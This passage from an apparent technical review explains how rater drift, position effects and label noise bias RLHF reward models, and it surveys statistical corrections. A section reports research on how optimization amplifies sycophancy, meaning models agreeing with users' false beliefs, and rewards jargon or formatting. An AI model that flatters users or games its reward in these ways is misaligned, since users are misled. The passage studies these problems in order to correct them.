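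Effects that persist in one direction don't cancel. If a state affects a share f of the labels and raises the probability of choosing A by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With 20% of labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, a 50% probability of choosing A becomes 53%, and the fitted reward gap goes from 0 to 0.12. Chance typically moves the share by 5 points in a sample of 100 labels, which would hide the shift, but by only half a point in a sample of 10,000, so the reward model will learn the extra 3 points as if they were a real preference. This happens even if every rater works independently.

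Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these figures as illustrations. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but no measurements of the effect. They suspect that raters under strain favor replies that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay advice. But the evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and little of it concerns people who compare answers.

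*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies a broader problem called hidden context, which is any information that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or the date of the comparison. The paper proves that with unlimited data, and raters who compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank outputs by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an output wins against the others.

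When raters' preferences change during labeling, the reward model can score one answer above another that beats it in most comparisons. Suppose that for the first 60% of a campaign, raters rank a detailed answer first, a brief one second and a jokey one last. For the rest, they rank the brief answer first, the jokey one second and the detailed one last. The detailed answer beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, while the brief one beats the detailed one in 40% and the jokey one in all of them. Averaged across the two opponents, the win rate is 60% for the detailed answer and 70% for the brief one, so the reward model scores the brief one higher. Without the jokey answer in the data, the detailed one would have scored higher.

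### A length bonus that depends on the schedule

Suppose raters' choice of the longer of two equally good answers rises from 50% in the first half of a campaign to 70% in the second. The campaign covers coding and medical prompts in equal numbers, and raters feel the same about length in both. What the reward model learns depends on the schedule:

| Schedule | Length bonus for coding | Length bonus for medicine |
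|---|---|---|
| Coding first, medicine last | 0 | 0.85 |
| Medicine first, coding last | 0.85 | 0 |
| Both interleaved throughout | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Under the first schedule, the labels would seem to show that people want longer medical answers but have no such preference for code. That would sound plausible, since medical questions often need caveats, and the developer couldn't check it without a record of the order of the labels. The reverse schedule would support the opposite conclusion. A gradual rise would distort the reward model less. If the share climbed steadily from 50% to 70%, it would average 55% for the first topic and 65% for the second, with bonuses of 0.20 and 0.62.

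Interleaving the topics removes the false difference between them. Raters then choose the longer answer 60% of the time in both topics, so the reward model learns a length bonus of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 for each. But this bonus doesn't match the raters' preferences at either stage of labeling.

### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF. Wu trained several copies each of two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

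One measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen answer outscores the rejected one. Wu estimated that reversing 16.3% of labels halves the smaller model's margin, and reversing 32.6% halves the larger model's. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, changed little at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% reversed, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance level.

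Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference between the two measures. If raters choose A with probability P, and a random share e of the labels is reversed, the recorded share for A is:

0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (P − 0.5)

If 20% of labels are randomly reversed, A's win rate in a pair falls from 90% to 74%. The fitted score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher. Random reversals bring the scores closer together without changing their expected order, as long as fewer than 50% of labels are reversed.

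Random reversals still do some harm. When preferences are weak and a fraction e of labels is reversed, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to estimate the preferences equally well. That is 2.8 times as many with 20% reversed and 6.3 times as many with 30%. Wu also found that models trained with 10% of labels reversed disagreed with the uncorrupted model on 11% of test pairs, though two uncorrupted training runs would probably disagree on some pairs too.

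The models trained on corrupted labels also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. With 50% reversed, when the labels carry no information, the rank correlation was 0.39. Random label errors can therefore bias scores toward a particular feature.

Wu then tested whether the scores could still be used to pick out good answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and Wu used the reward model to select the highest-scoring answer from groups of up to 64 (best-of-N selection). The uncorrupted reward model then scored the selected answers. Selection raised this score by 0.335 with the original labels, but was no better than picking at random with 50% of the labels reversed.

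The highest score from every corrupted model kept rising as the groups got larger. That would happen with any scores, because the highest of 64 is usually higher than the highest of 8, so the rise isn't evidence of better answers. The judge was trained on HH-RLHF labels, so the result measures agreement with the uncorrupted model more than with people.

The effect also depended on which labels Wu reversed. Both models kept most of their signal when Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, but nearly lost it when Wu reversed those on the 30% with the smallest. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. Raters are probably also least consistent on these pairs. However, Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas a rater who answered at random would reverse about half. The experiment therefore shows what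 happens when raters are consistently wrong about close pairs, which is worse than being unsure.

Reversing labels imitates instability but doesn't measure how much real labels contain. Participants in Wu's human study agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and Wu suggests that real datasets may be approaching the point at which the margin halves. But people can disagree with each other even when each person's preferences are stable. Wu also estimates that 10% to 15% of HH-RLHF's labels were already wrong, so the total error in each condition was higher than the share reversed.

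Large errors can go unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, but people discovered the bug only by inspecting the data, months after the dataset's release.

### How much random error is tolerable

Other experiments also suggest that reward models can cope with many random errors. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) trained reward models in more than 12,000 setups, using existing reward models in place of human raters. They varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38% and measured how much the trained models improved best-of-500 selection. Bradley-Terry models did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. With more errors, classifiers that judged each answer separately held up better. Sun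 and colleagues argue that a reward model used for optimization only has to put answers in the right order, which random errors tend to preserve.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from their noise-free versions. The results still followed the scaling trend the theory predicts, but the fit was slightly looser. The researchers suspect that it takes more comparisons for the noise to average out.

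A third of the labels were wrong, but both experiments generated these errors in the way that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The simulated raters made more mistakes on close pairs, each mistake was independent of the others, and the better answer won more than half the time on every pair. Under those conditions, a reward model trained on enough labels will recover the right order. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), errors in real preference data also depend on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Whether these errors average out depends on whether unsure raters lean the same way.

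### Errors that share a direction

Suppose raters have no preference about length, so the longer of two equally good answers wins 50% of the time. If a random 30% of the labels are reversed, the longer answer still wins 50% of the time, and the reward model learns no bonus for length. Now suppose instead that tired raters switch from the shorter answer to the longer one in 5% of comparisons. The longer answer then wins 55% of the time, and the reward model learns a length bonus of 0.20. The model learns a false preference for length only in the second case, even though that dataset has a sixth as many wrong labels.

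Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, showed how few labels this can take. They started with 71,600 preference pairs, from which they had removed all answers containing lists or bold text. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers were the same except for the formatting, and always labeled the formatted one as better. To test the resulting reward models, they used 200 new pairs that also differed only in formatting:

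| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | Lists preferred | Bold text preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 77.5% | 88% |

This is close to a worst case because the added labels all agreed with one another, nothing else distinguished the two answers, and no other examples in the data contradicted the labels. Drifting raters would produce a weaker pattern, with many exceptions. Still, 500 consistent labels changed how these reward models scored lists and bold text, whereas reversing about 16,000 random labels lowered the accuracy of Wu's smaller model by less than one point.

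The percentages in the table show how often the formatted answer got a higher score, not how much higher the score was. If raters choose lists 55% of the time, other things being equal, a perfectly fitted reward model will score the version with a list higher every time. Best-of-N selection uses only the ranking, so it will always choose the list over an otherwise equal answer, even though raters only slightly prefer lists.

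*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of the training data for four reward models. When only one of two answers had a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When the researchers rewrote answers to add structure and changed as little else as possible, the reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. The higher rate alone doesn't show that the models exaggerated the raters' preference, and people who judged the rewritten pairs mostly agreed with the models.

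Bharadwaj and colleagues' results on jargon and vagueness are more worrying. Raters had chosen the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time in the training data. But when jargon or vagueness was the main difference between two answers, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges more than half the time. Across the five features studied, having more of the feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Perhaps answers with jargon were often better for other reasons, and the models learned to reward the jargon itself. A reward model could learn to reward a feature that happened to be common in the winning answers late in a campaign in the same way.

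Developers usually test a reward model on labels they held back from training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that this test can't expose a bias if the same raters supplied the test labels under the same conditions. In the length example, a reward model that wrongly rewards long medical answers would do better on the held-back labels than one that doesn't. Pairs of answers that differ in only one feature are a better test, provided people outside the campaign judge them too.

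### What optimization adds

Once a reward model contains a bias, training a language model on its scores can enlarge it. In the ideal case, where training finds the best trade-off between the reward and the penalty for diverging from the reference model, the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

(probability under the reference model) × e^(score / k)

Here k is the strength of the penalty. A bonus of 0.41 for long answers therefore multiplies the odds of a long answer by e^(0.41/k). If the language model initially writes long and short answers equally often, and they are otherwise equally good, the result is:

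| Raters choose the longer answer | Length bonus | Long answers after training, k = 1 | Long answers after training, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 53% | 0.12 | 53% | 77% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | Over 99.9% |

With k at 1, the language model would reproduce the raters' split. A weaker penalty would make it exaggerate the split, turning even the 3-point shift from the earlier example into a clear tendency. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and differences in quality also affect which answers win.

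Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They used a reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. The language model already used a lot of lists and bold text, and training made it use them more, even with the reward model that had not been trained on any deliberately biased pairs.

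Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimization makes a language model agree more with users' false beliefs. Weak optimization increases agreement if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones. They trace this difference to the raters by averaging, over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, a positive average means that the reward model favors agreement.

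Because this measure averages log-odds, a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing is dangerous. The agreeing answer wins slightly more than half of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are −0.08, so the reward model scores correction higher on average. Strong optimization can still lead to agreement if a few agreeing answers have extremely high scores.

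To measure how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. As N grew, best-of-N selection chose agreeing answers more often on those questions and less often on the rest. Optimization thus strengthened the reward model's existing preference, which favored the correction on most questions.

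The experiment starts from finished reward models, so it doesn't show how much of their bias came from raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because people may favor answers that match their own mistaken beliefs. A developer could test this by having the prompt's writer and other raters label the same pairs of answers.

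Familiarity may cause a similar problem. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters gave higher helpfulness ratings to answers to which a base language model (one trained only to predict text) assigned higher probability. The researchers cite the mere-exposure effect as one possible reason. But typical text may also be clearer, and they didn't test whether the preference grew as raters read more answers.

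In their derivation, a preference for typical text with weight α raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/k. If two jokes are equally good and the reference model tells them 60% and 40% of the time, an exponent of 2 changes the split to 69% and 31%, and an exponent of 5 changes it to 88% and 12%. With many jokes, the language model tells the same one nearly every time, a failure called mode collapse. Their estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, can't be used directly in this formula, because the estimates are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

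More data would not remove the raters' preference for typical text from the reward model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward contains this preference. The paper's experiments, which train on example answers instead of preferences, show that models can also be more varied than the human text they should match. A developer therefore has to measure the variety of a model's answers before and after preference training to find out whether the raters' preference for typical text has reduced it.

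## Correcting for order, learning and drift in the model

A developer who has stored the side, order, rater and date of every label can add them to the formula that turns scores into choices. The extra terms absorb effects that would otherwise end up in the scores. When using the reward model, the developer drops these terms or fixes their values. The simplest correction adds one number. Nearly all the evidence for the most demanding corrections, which let preferences change over time, comes from simulations.

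### A term for position

In 1977, Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley-Terry model to order effects. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) describes their change as a constant shift in the log-odds, which also suits home advantage in sports or playing white in chess. For two answers:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = r(A) − r(B) + b × z

P is the probability of choosing A, z is 1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second, and b is the position effect. If raters choose A 70% of the time when it comes first and 55% when it comes second, the log-odds are 0.85 and 0.20. The score gap is half their sum, about 0.52, and b is half their difference, about 0.32.

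Randomly swapping sides gives nearly the same result here as including an order term. A wins 70% of the time when shown first and 55% when shown second, which averages to 62.5% and corresponds to a gap of 0.51. The order term matters more when the sides are unbalanced. If A came first in 90% of showings, it would win 68.5% of them, and a model without the term would estimate the gap at 0.78.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, prove when the data can separate the effect of position from quality. The comparisons must link all the answers together, and then showing one pair in both orders is enough. Showing each pair in only one order can also work. For example, if A is shown before B, B before C, and A before C, the log-odds of the first two comparisons add up to those of the third plus b, the position effect. This method assumes that score gaps add up, so raters who switch criteria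 between pairs could produce a false position effect. If a new model's answers always come first and the old model's always second, no number of labels will separate position from quality.

Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges in both orders, and their rankings held up when the display order was unbalanced. But their formula for human judgments has no position term, so this isn't a test on human raters. Standard software, such as the package described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), can fit a position term. A developer training a neural reward model can add the position term, b, as one more trainable number.

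With a single b, the model gives position the same effect on every rater at every stage. In the Danish travel survey, the bias toward the left-hand option shrank quickly after the first choice, so it makes sense to add a separate b for each rater's first few comparisons.

### A term for the previous item

A lag term lets the previous choice affect the present one. To test whether picking a long answer leads to picking another, the developer can add:

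c × (previous choice) × (present pair)

The first factor is 1 if the rater's last pick was the longer answer and −1 if it was the shorter. The second is 1 if A is now the longer answer and −1 if it is the shorter. If c is positive, the rater tends to repeat the last choice of length (carryover), and if c is negative, the rater tends to switch (contrast). With c at 0.1 and two equally good answers, a rater picks the longer one 52.5% of the time after picking the longer answer last time, and 47.5% after picking the shorter.

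Estimating carry-over from one choice to the next requires the order of each rater's labels and an estimate of each rater's usual taste. Without that estimate, stable differences between people look like carry-over. Suppose half the raters always pick the longer answer with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.3. After a long pick, the next pick is long 58% of the time, and after a short pick, 42%. The fitted carry-over coefficient c would be 0.32 even though no choice influenced another. Estimating each rater's taste from the same labels fixes this but introduces a smaller error in the opposite direction, a false correlation of about −0.05 between successive choices with 20 labels per rater.

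There is little evidence that lag terms improve preference data. *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds* (2018) includes a model in which each label an annotator gives depends on their previous one, but the words in a sentence are related anyway, unlike shuffled pairs of answers. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, runs of identical labels grew longer over the campaign for all three annotators. Either carry-over or one label becoming more common could explain this.

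A correction can also add more error than it removes. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) tested one on crowd workers who placed items in ten bands. In the first experiment, ranking the items by their scores worked well, and the correction overshot. The workers' scores depended on position, but the effect was small once averaged over all possible orders. When each rater sees the items in a separate random order, a lag term is therefore more useful for diagnosis than for changing the scores.

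### Parameters for each rater

Raters may differ in how strongly they lean to one side, how consistently they choose and how often they guess. Estimating a separate position effect for each rater takes a lot of data. With 20 labels on evenly matched pairs, a rater with no lean will typically appear to lean by about 0.45 in either direction, which is larger than the average effect in the example above. The usual remedy is to pull each rater's estimate toward the group average, more strongly when the rater has few labels.

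Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, propose a model called factorBT, in which a rater sometimes ignores the answers' quality:

P = q × S(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − q) × S(bias)

S(x) is the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The rater judges the items with probability q and otherwise responds to something irrelevant, such as the side of the screen or the page design. Each rater has their own q and sensitivity to each irrelevant feature.

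Researchers tested factorBT on 13,856 comparisons in which 624 workers judged which of two texts was harder to read. They then added simulated spammers who always chose the first text, until there were as many spammers as real workers. Of the methods compared, only factorBT's accuracy stayed stable. It was also the most accurate before they added any spammers, which suggests that the real workers had some position bias.

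FactorBT did less well when the biases were mixed. In a comparison of search results, half the added spammers always chose the left side and half always chose the search engine Yandex. An older model, CrowdBT, looked more stable in this case, although it has no position term. CrowdBT gives each rater a probability of reporting the opposite of what the scores imply, so it treats a rater who always picks the left side as answering at random and effectively ignores that rater's labels. Bugakova and colleagues say the mixed case needs more study. Individual biases were also hard to recover, even in a simulation where factorBT's assumptions held exactly. Each worker made about 40 comparisons, and the estimated sensitivities correlated with the true ones at only about 0.5.

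The developer has to declare in advance which features are irrelevant. This is safe for the side of the screen an answer appears on, but not for the answer's length. If raters really want shorter answers, a model that treats length as a bias will remove part of their real preference.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler model, in which a rater either judges a pair carefully or guesses at random. If careful raters choose A over B 90% of the time, a rater who guesses on a fifth of the pairs chooses A 82% of the time. A careful rater with a weaker preference could produce the same rate, so labels on that pair alone can't separate the two, however many there are. They can be told apart on pairs with an obvious winner, because the careful rater will get nearly all of them right and the guesser only about 90%.

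### Filtering, weighting and noise-robust losses

A developer can also remove suspicious labels or give them less weight, without modeling a rater's errors in detail. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each pair has one true answer: A, B or a tie. Its algorithm estimates these answers from the raters' votes, measures how well each rater matches them, and then estimates the answers again, giving reliable raters more influence. It repeats the last two steps until the results settle, and drops the pairs it classes as ties. During training, pairs on which reliable raters agree count for more. If five equally reliable raters split 3 to 2, the pair gets a weight of about 0.51, compared with 0.88 if they all agree.

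The main test used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on it with direct preference optimization (DPO) and compared the results on two benchmarks in which an AI judge picks between the model's answers and a reference model's:

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
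| DPO without the pairs raters felt least sure about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| DPO with weighting and reliability estimates | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| DPO with weighting only | 35.8% | 42.5% |

The full method usually helped with other models and training methods too. Part of the gain may come from dropping contested pairs, since the share classed as ties rose from 12% to 29%. A second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers used each label's place in the list as a stand-in for the rater's identity. "Rater 3" could therefore be many different people, but most results still improved, so knowing which raters are reliable probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

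Huang and colleagues say their "true preference" is a statistical summary, not a claim that one answer is correct, but their algorithm still counts a stable minority taste as error. If seven raters always prefer warm answers and three always prefer brief ones, the three get low reliability scores, even though none of the ten ever changes an answer. Each rater's reliability is also a single fixed number, so someone who labels 120 items carefully and 80 carelessly gets one average weight for all 200. If most raters drift together, new raters who still judge as ordinary users do will get low reliability scores.

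Noise-robust losses need no information about individual raters. The common version assumes that a fraction e of labels is randomly reversed:

P(recorded choice is A) = (1 − e) × S(r(A) − r(B)) + e × S(r(B) − r(A))

Training on this formula restores the score gaps that random errors shrink, but the developer has to know e, and the correction enlarges errors that share a direction. In the earlier case, tiredness moves the longer answer's share from 50% to 55%, a false length bonus of 0.20. *How Humans Help LLMs* cites reports of noise above 20% in many preference datasets. If the developer therefore set e to 0.2, the calculated error-free share would be (0.55 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 58%, and the false bonus would grow to 0.34.

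In the sentiment study, dropping the fastest labels would have removed mostly late ones without clearly improving quality. The annotators' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, and tweets on which they agreed took about as long as those on which they disagreed.

### Predicting at a chosen stage of experience

All these corrections assume that each rater stays the same. An experience term drops that assumption. If n is the number of comparisons the rater has already made, and length is the feature that may change in value:

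ln(P / (1 − P)) = λ(n) × [r(A) − r(B) + w(n) × d]

Here d is 1 if A is longer and −1 if it is shorter, and the scores r cover everything except length. The weight w(n) lets taste vary with n, and λ(n) does the same for consistency. The developer fits the model to all the labels, then sets n to the chosen target stage and scores answers with the w for that stage.

Suppose new raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and the length bonus w falls steadily until, after 200 comparisons, they pick it 40% of the time. A model without the experience term would estimate an average bonus of about zero. With the term, w falls from 0.41 to −0.41. To predict what occasional users would prefer, the developer might set n, the number of comparisons completed, to 10. This gives a bonus of 0.36 and predicts that they would choose the longer answer 59% of the time. To predict practiced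 judgment, the developer would set n to 200. Training only on each rater's first 20 labels would also capture early taste, but it would discard 90% of the data. With the experience term, the model can still use late labels to estimate the parts of the score that don't change.

This correction works only if raters judged each kind of item at several levels of experience. In the earlier scheduling example, everyone judged code first and medical answers last. If they chose the longer answer 60% of the time for code and 40% for medicine, the developer can't tell from the labels whether their taste changed or the topics differ. New raters might choose the longer medical answer 60% of the time or 40%, and the software's prediction depends on which terms the developer included. Spreading topics over the campaign solves this, but separating the effect of experience from those of calendar time and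 model version also requires staggering hiring and storing outputs.

Much of the change in repeated-choice surveys happened in the first few questions, and fitting w(n) as a straight line over 200 comparisons would miss it. Estimating separate values for comparisons 1 to 5, 6 to 25, 26 to 100 and later ones is safer, but as with anchor comparisons, detecting a 5-point shift between two stages takes roughly 1,500 independent labels at each.

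### Scores that change over time

An experience term specifies in advance which features may change in value. The dynamic Bradley-Terry model lets every score change:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = r(A, t) − r(B, t)

According to *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023), Fahrmeir and Tutz first applied such a model to sports results in 1994, and a version of it underlies the Glicko rating system. The formula that accounts for competitors improving or declining in sports also applies to labeling, although there the raters change while the answers stay the same.

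Fitting the model separately for each week usually fails, because a week may contain too few comparisons to link all the items. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020) also uses labels from nearby times, giving them less weight the further they are from the target date. With a bell-shaped weighting and a width of two weeks, a label two weeks from the target date counts 0.61 times as much as one from that date, and a label four weeks away counts 0.14 times as much. The developer then fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the weighted labels. An item needs no comparisons in the target week, as long as the weighted data contain a chain of wins from every item to every other.

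Estimating scores that change over time requires more data. By the error rates Bong and colleagues derive, halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons when scores are fixed and about eight times as many when they change smoothly. They tested the method on simulated data and American football results.

This model is harder to use on preference data for two reasons. First, most AI outputs appear only once or a few times, which is too few to estimate how each one's score changes. Developers would instead have to let the weights of shared features, such as length or caution, vary over time. Second, the model detects only relative changes. If raters came to dislike every answer equally, as the rising share of "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena might suggest, the gaps between scores would stay the same.

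### Giving older labels less weight

Giving more weight to labels made near a chosen date can recover raters' preferences at that date. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) estimate only the most recent preferences. Their method, non-stationary DPO, multiplies each label's contribution to the training loss by a discount factor raised to the power of the label's age in time steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, a label 20 steps older than the newest gets 0.36 times the newest label's weight, and one 50 steps older gets 0.08 times. The same weights also work for training a separate reward model.

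If preferences haven't changed, the discount wastes data. With equal numbers of labels in each of 100 steps, a discount of 0.95 leaves about as much information as 39 undiscounted steps, so random errors in the estimates are about 1.6 times as large. In the paper's experiments, the method nevertheless matched ordinary DPO on a dataset without drift.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on data in which they had simulated all the drift. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs on which the trained model agreed with the final preferences:

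| Data | Simulated change | Advantage over ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions on global issues | Answers shift gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% |
| UltraFeedback and harmlessness prompts | One reward model's labels suddenly replace another's | Up to 20 points |
| Harmlessness prompts | Labels shift gradually from favoring helpfulness to favoring safety | Over 10 points |

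In some of the UltraFeedback tests, the old and new reward models disagreed on 90% or more of the training pairs. When they disagreed on 70% or fewer, non-stationary DPO did about as well as ordinary DPO. If raters go from choosing the longer answer 50% of the time to 60% during a labeling campaign, that is a far smaller change, so these results give little reason to expect non-stationary DPO to help much.

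The discount also has to suit the speed of the change. In the harmlessness experiments, Son and colleagues calculated it from the date of the switch, which they had chosen themselves. Their formula gives about 0.91 for a switch at step 51 of 100 and 0.76 for one at step 81. Their theoretical guarantee also requires a known limit on the total drift. In another experiment on a small artificial dataset, the final accuracy was similar for discounts from 0.5 to 0.9, so the exact value may not matter much.

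Adding the time step to each prompt and training with ordinary DPO made no meaningful difference in the survey experiment. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will account for a rater's experience just because the prompt includes that experience.

Discounting older labels assumes that present preferences matter most, which is reasonable when a fact or a social norm has changed. But in a labeling campaign, the newest labels often come from the most practiced or most tired raters. A developer who wants to capture the taste of occasional users could reverse the discount, so that a rater's first comparisons count most. Weighting by calendar date also gives different results from weighting by each rater's experience once new people join, because a label from the last week may be someone's first.

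### When the person is still learning

Down-weighting old labels helps only if the later ones are better. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an assistant that acts on the choices of people who are still finding out what they like. A bandit is a standard problem in which someone repeatedly picks among options with unknown average rewards. In the assistive version, the person suggests an option, the assistant decides which option to use, and the person experiences the result. The assistant sees the suggestions but never the rewards. In the inverse bandit, the assistant only watches and tries to infer what the person values.

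Most preference learning treats the person as a noisy expert who knows the best option and usually picks it. If that is true, the assistant can use whichever option the person has suggested most often, and on average it will make only a limited number of mistakes, however long the task lasts.

The same strategy can fail permanently with a learner. Suppose a user knows that plain summaries suit them half the time and is trying a new style that would suit them 70% of the time. If the first new-style summary disappoints, which has a 30% chance of happening, a user who always picks whatever has worked best so far will go back to plain summaries. The assistant keeps providing them, so the user never gets the experience that would correct the mistake. After 50 requests, the user has asked for the plain style 49 times. The new style is better for this user, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those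 requests would put the plain style ahead by about 3.9, and more requests would only make that wrong estimate look more certain.

Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant can avoid this trap if the person most often picks the option with the best results so far. The assistant has to keep retrying every option, but less and less often, and otherwise follow the person's most frequent suggestion. The retries give the person enough experience of each option to recognize the best one.

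An assistant can also help people who learn badly, provided their choices reveal what they experienced. Someone who repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure never settles on the best one. But the assistant can infer from each choice whether the last result was good, so it can track the results and learn which option is best. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this pair lost 3.5 points of reward compared with always using the best option, close to the 3.2 lost by the best learner working alone.

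In the other simulations, when the assistant treated learners as noisy experts, four of the five types did worse than with no assistance. Inferences from just five choices were worse than the starting guess for three of the five types. Assuming the wrong kind of learning could also do harm, and one type of learner benefited only when the assistant's model of it was correct. The simulated people were all simple programs, and real people may learn differently from any of them.

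The bandit model describes someone who uses the same assistant every day and sometimes asks for a different answer better than it describes a paid rater. Paid raters rarely experience the results of using the answers they rate, as with the tax answers mentioned earlier, and no statistical model can recover experience they never had.

Lock-in can still happen in a labeling campaign through the choice of which answers to show raters. Suppose early raters dislike jokes, and the developer trains a new model on their labels and uses it to write the next batch. That batch will contain few jokes, so later raters will have little chance to change the verdict. The developer could give them that chance by continuing to include a small random share of answers in styles the model now rarely uses, much as the successful assistant retries old options.

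### Tests on real rater histories

No published study appears to have fitted a model with changing preferences to the real histories of people comparing AI outputs and shown that it predicts the intended users' choices better than a fixed model does. The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 either simulate the drift or use other kinds of labels. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) mentions earlier methods in which an annotator's performance changes over time, but performance there means labeling items correctly. Mou and colleagues simulated experts of varying reliability using the accuracy curves of three real people sorting pictures, so the pattern of drift was real, but the task had right answers.

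In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on real early and late labels. Twenty-five people, including psychologists, teachers and adolescents, marked which of 20 techniques of social influence appeared in written dialogues. Each labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch. When they relabeled the first 30, they kept on average 65% of their labels for a technique, but the total number of labels hardly changed.

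The researchers then used either the early or the late labels of the same dialogues to teach AI models the task, and tested the models on the labels from the middle period. The scores measure overlap with those labels, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Model and method | Early labels | Late labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, shown 3 examples | 0.452 | 0.453 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, shown 30 examples | 0.521 | 0.536 |
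| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.268 | 0.275 |

Late labels did slightly better every time. Markiewicz and colleagues take this, along with more detailed written answers and a small rise in agreement among the experts, as a sign of higher quality. But the same people supplied the test labels after a session that answered questions about the task. The late labels also came after that session, while the early ones came before it. Late labels might therefore match the test better because they followed the same clarified instructions, even if they were no more accurate. The advantage also disappeared when the researchers accepted techniques marked by only two of the five annotators, instead of requiring three.

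Developers could run a better test on preference labels they already have. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that timestamps are often available, while breaks, workload and earlier content usually aren't recorded. With timestamps and anonymous rater codes, developers can reconstruct the order of each rater's labels and infer long breaks from the gaps between them.

The developer would fit several models to the same labels and compare their predictions on separate test labels: a plain Bradley-Terry model, one with a position term, one with an experience term and one that discounts old labels. The test labels should come from the people the reward model is meant to represent, such as newly recruited users for everyday taste or independent experts for accuracy. Labels held back from the campaign would contain the same drift. If the experience term doesn't improve predictions for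 the intended group, the developer should keep the simpler model.
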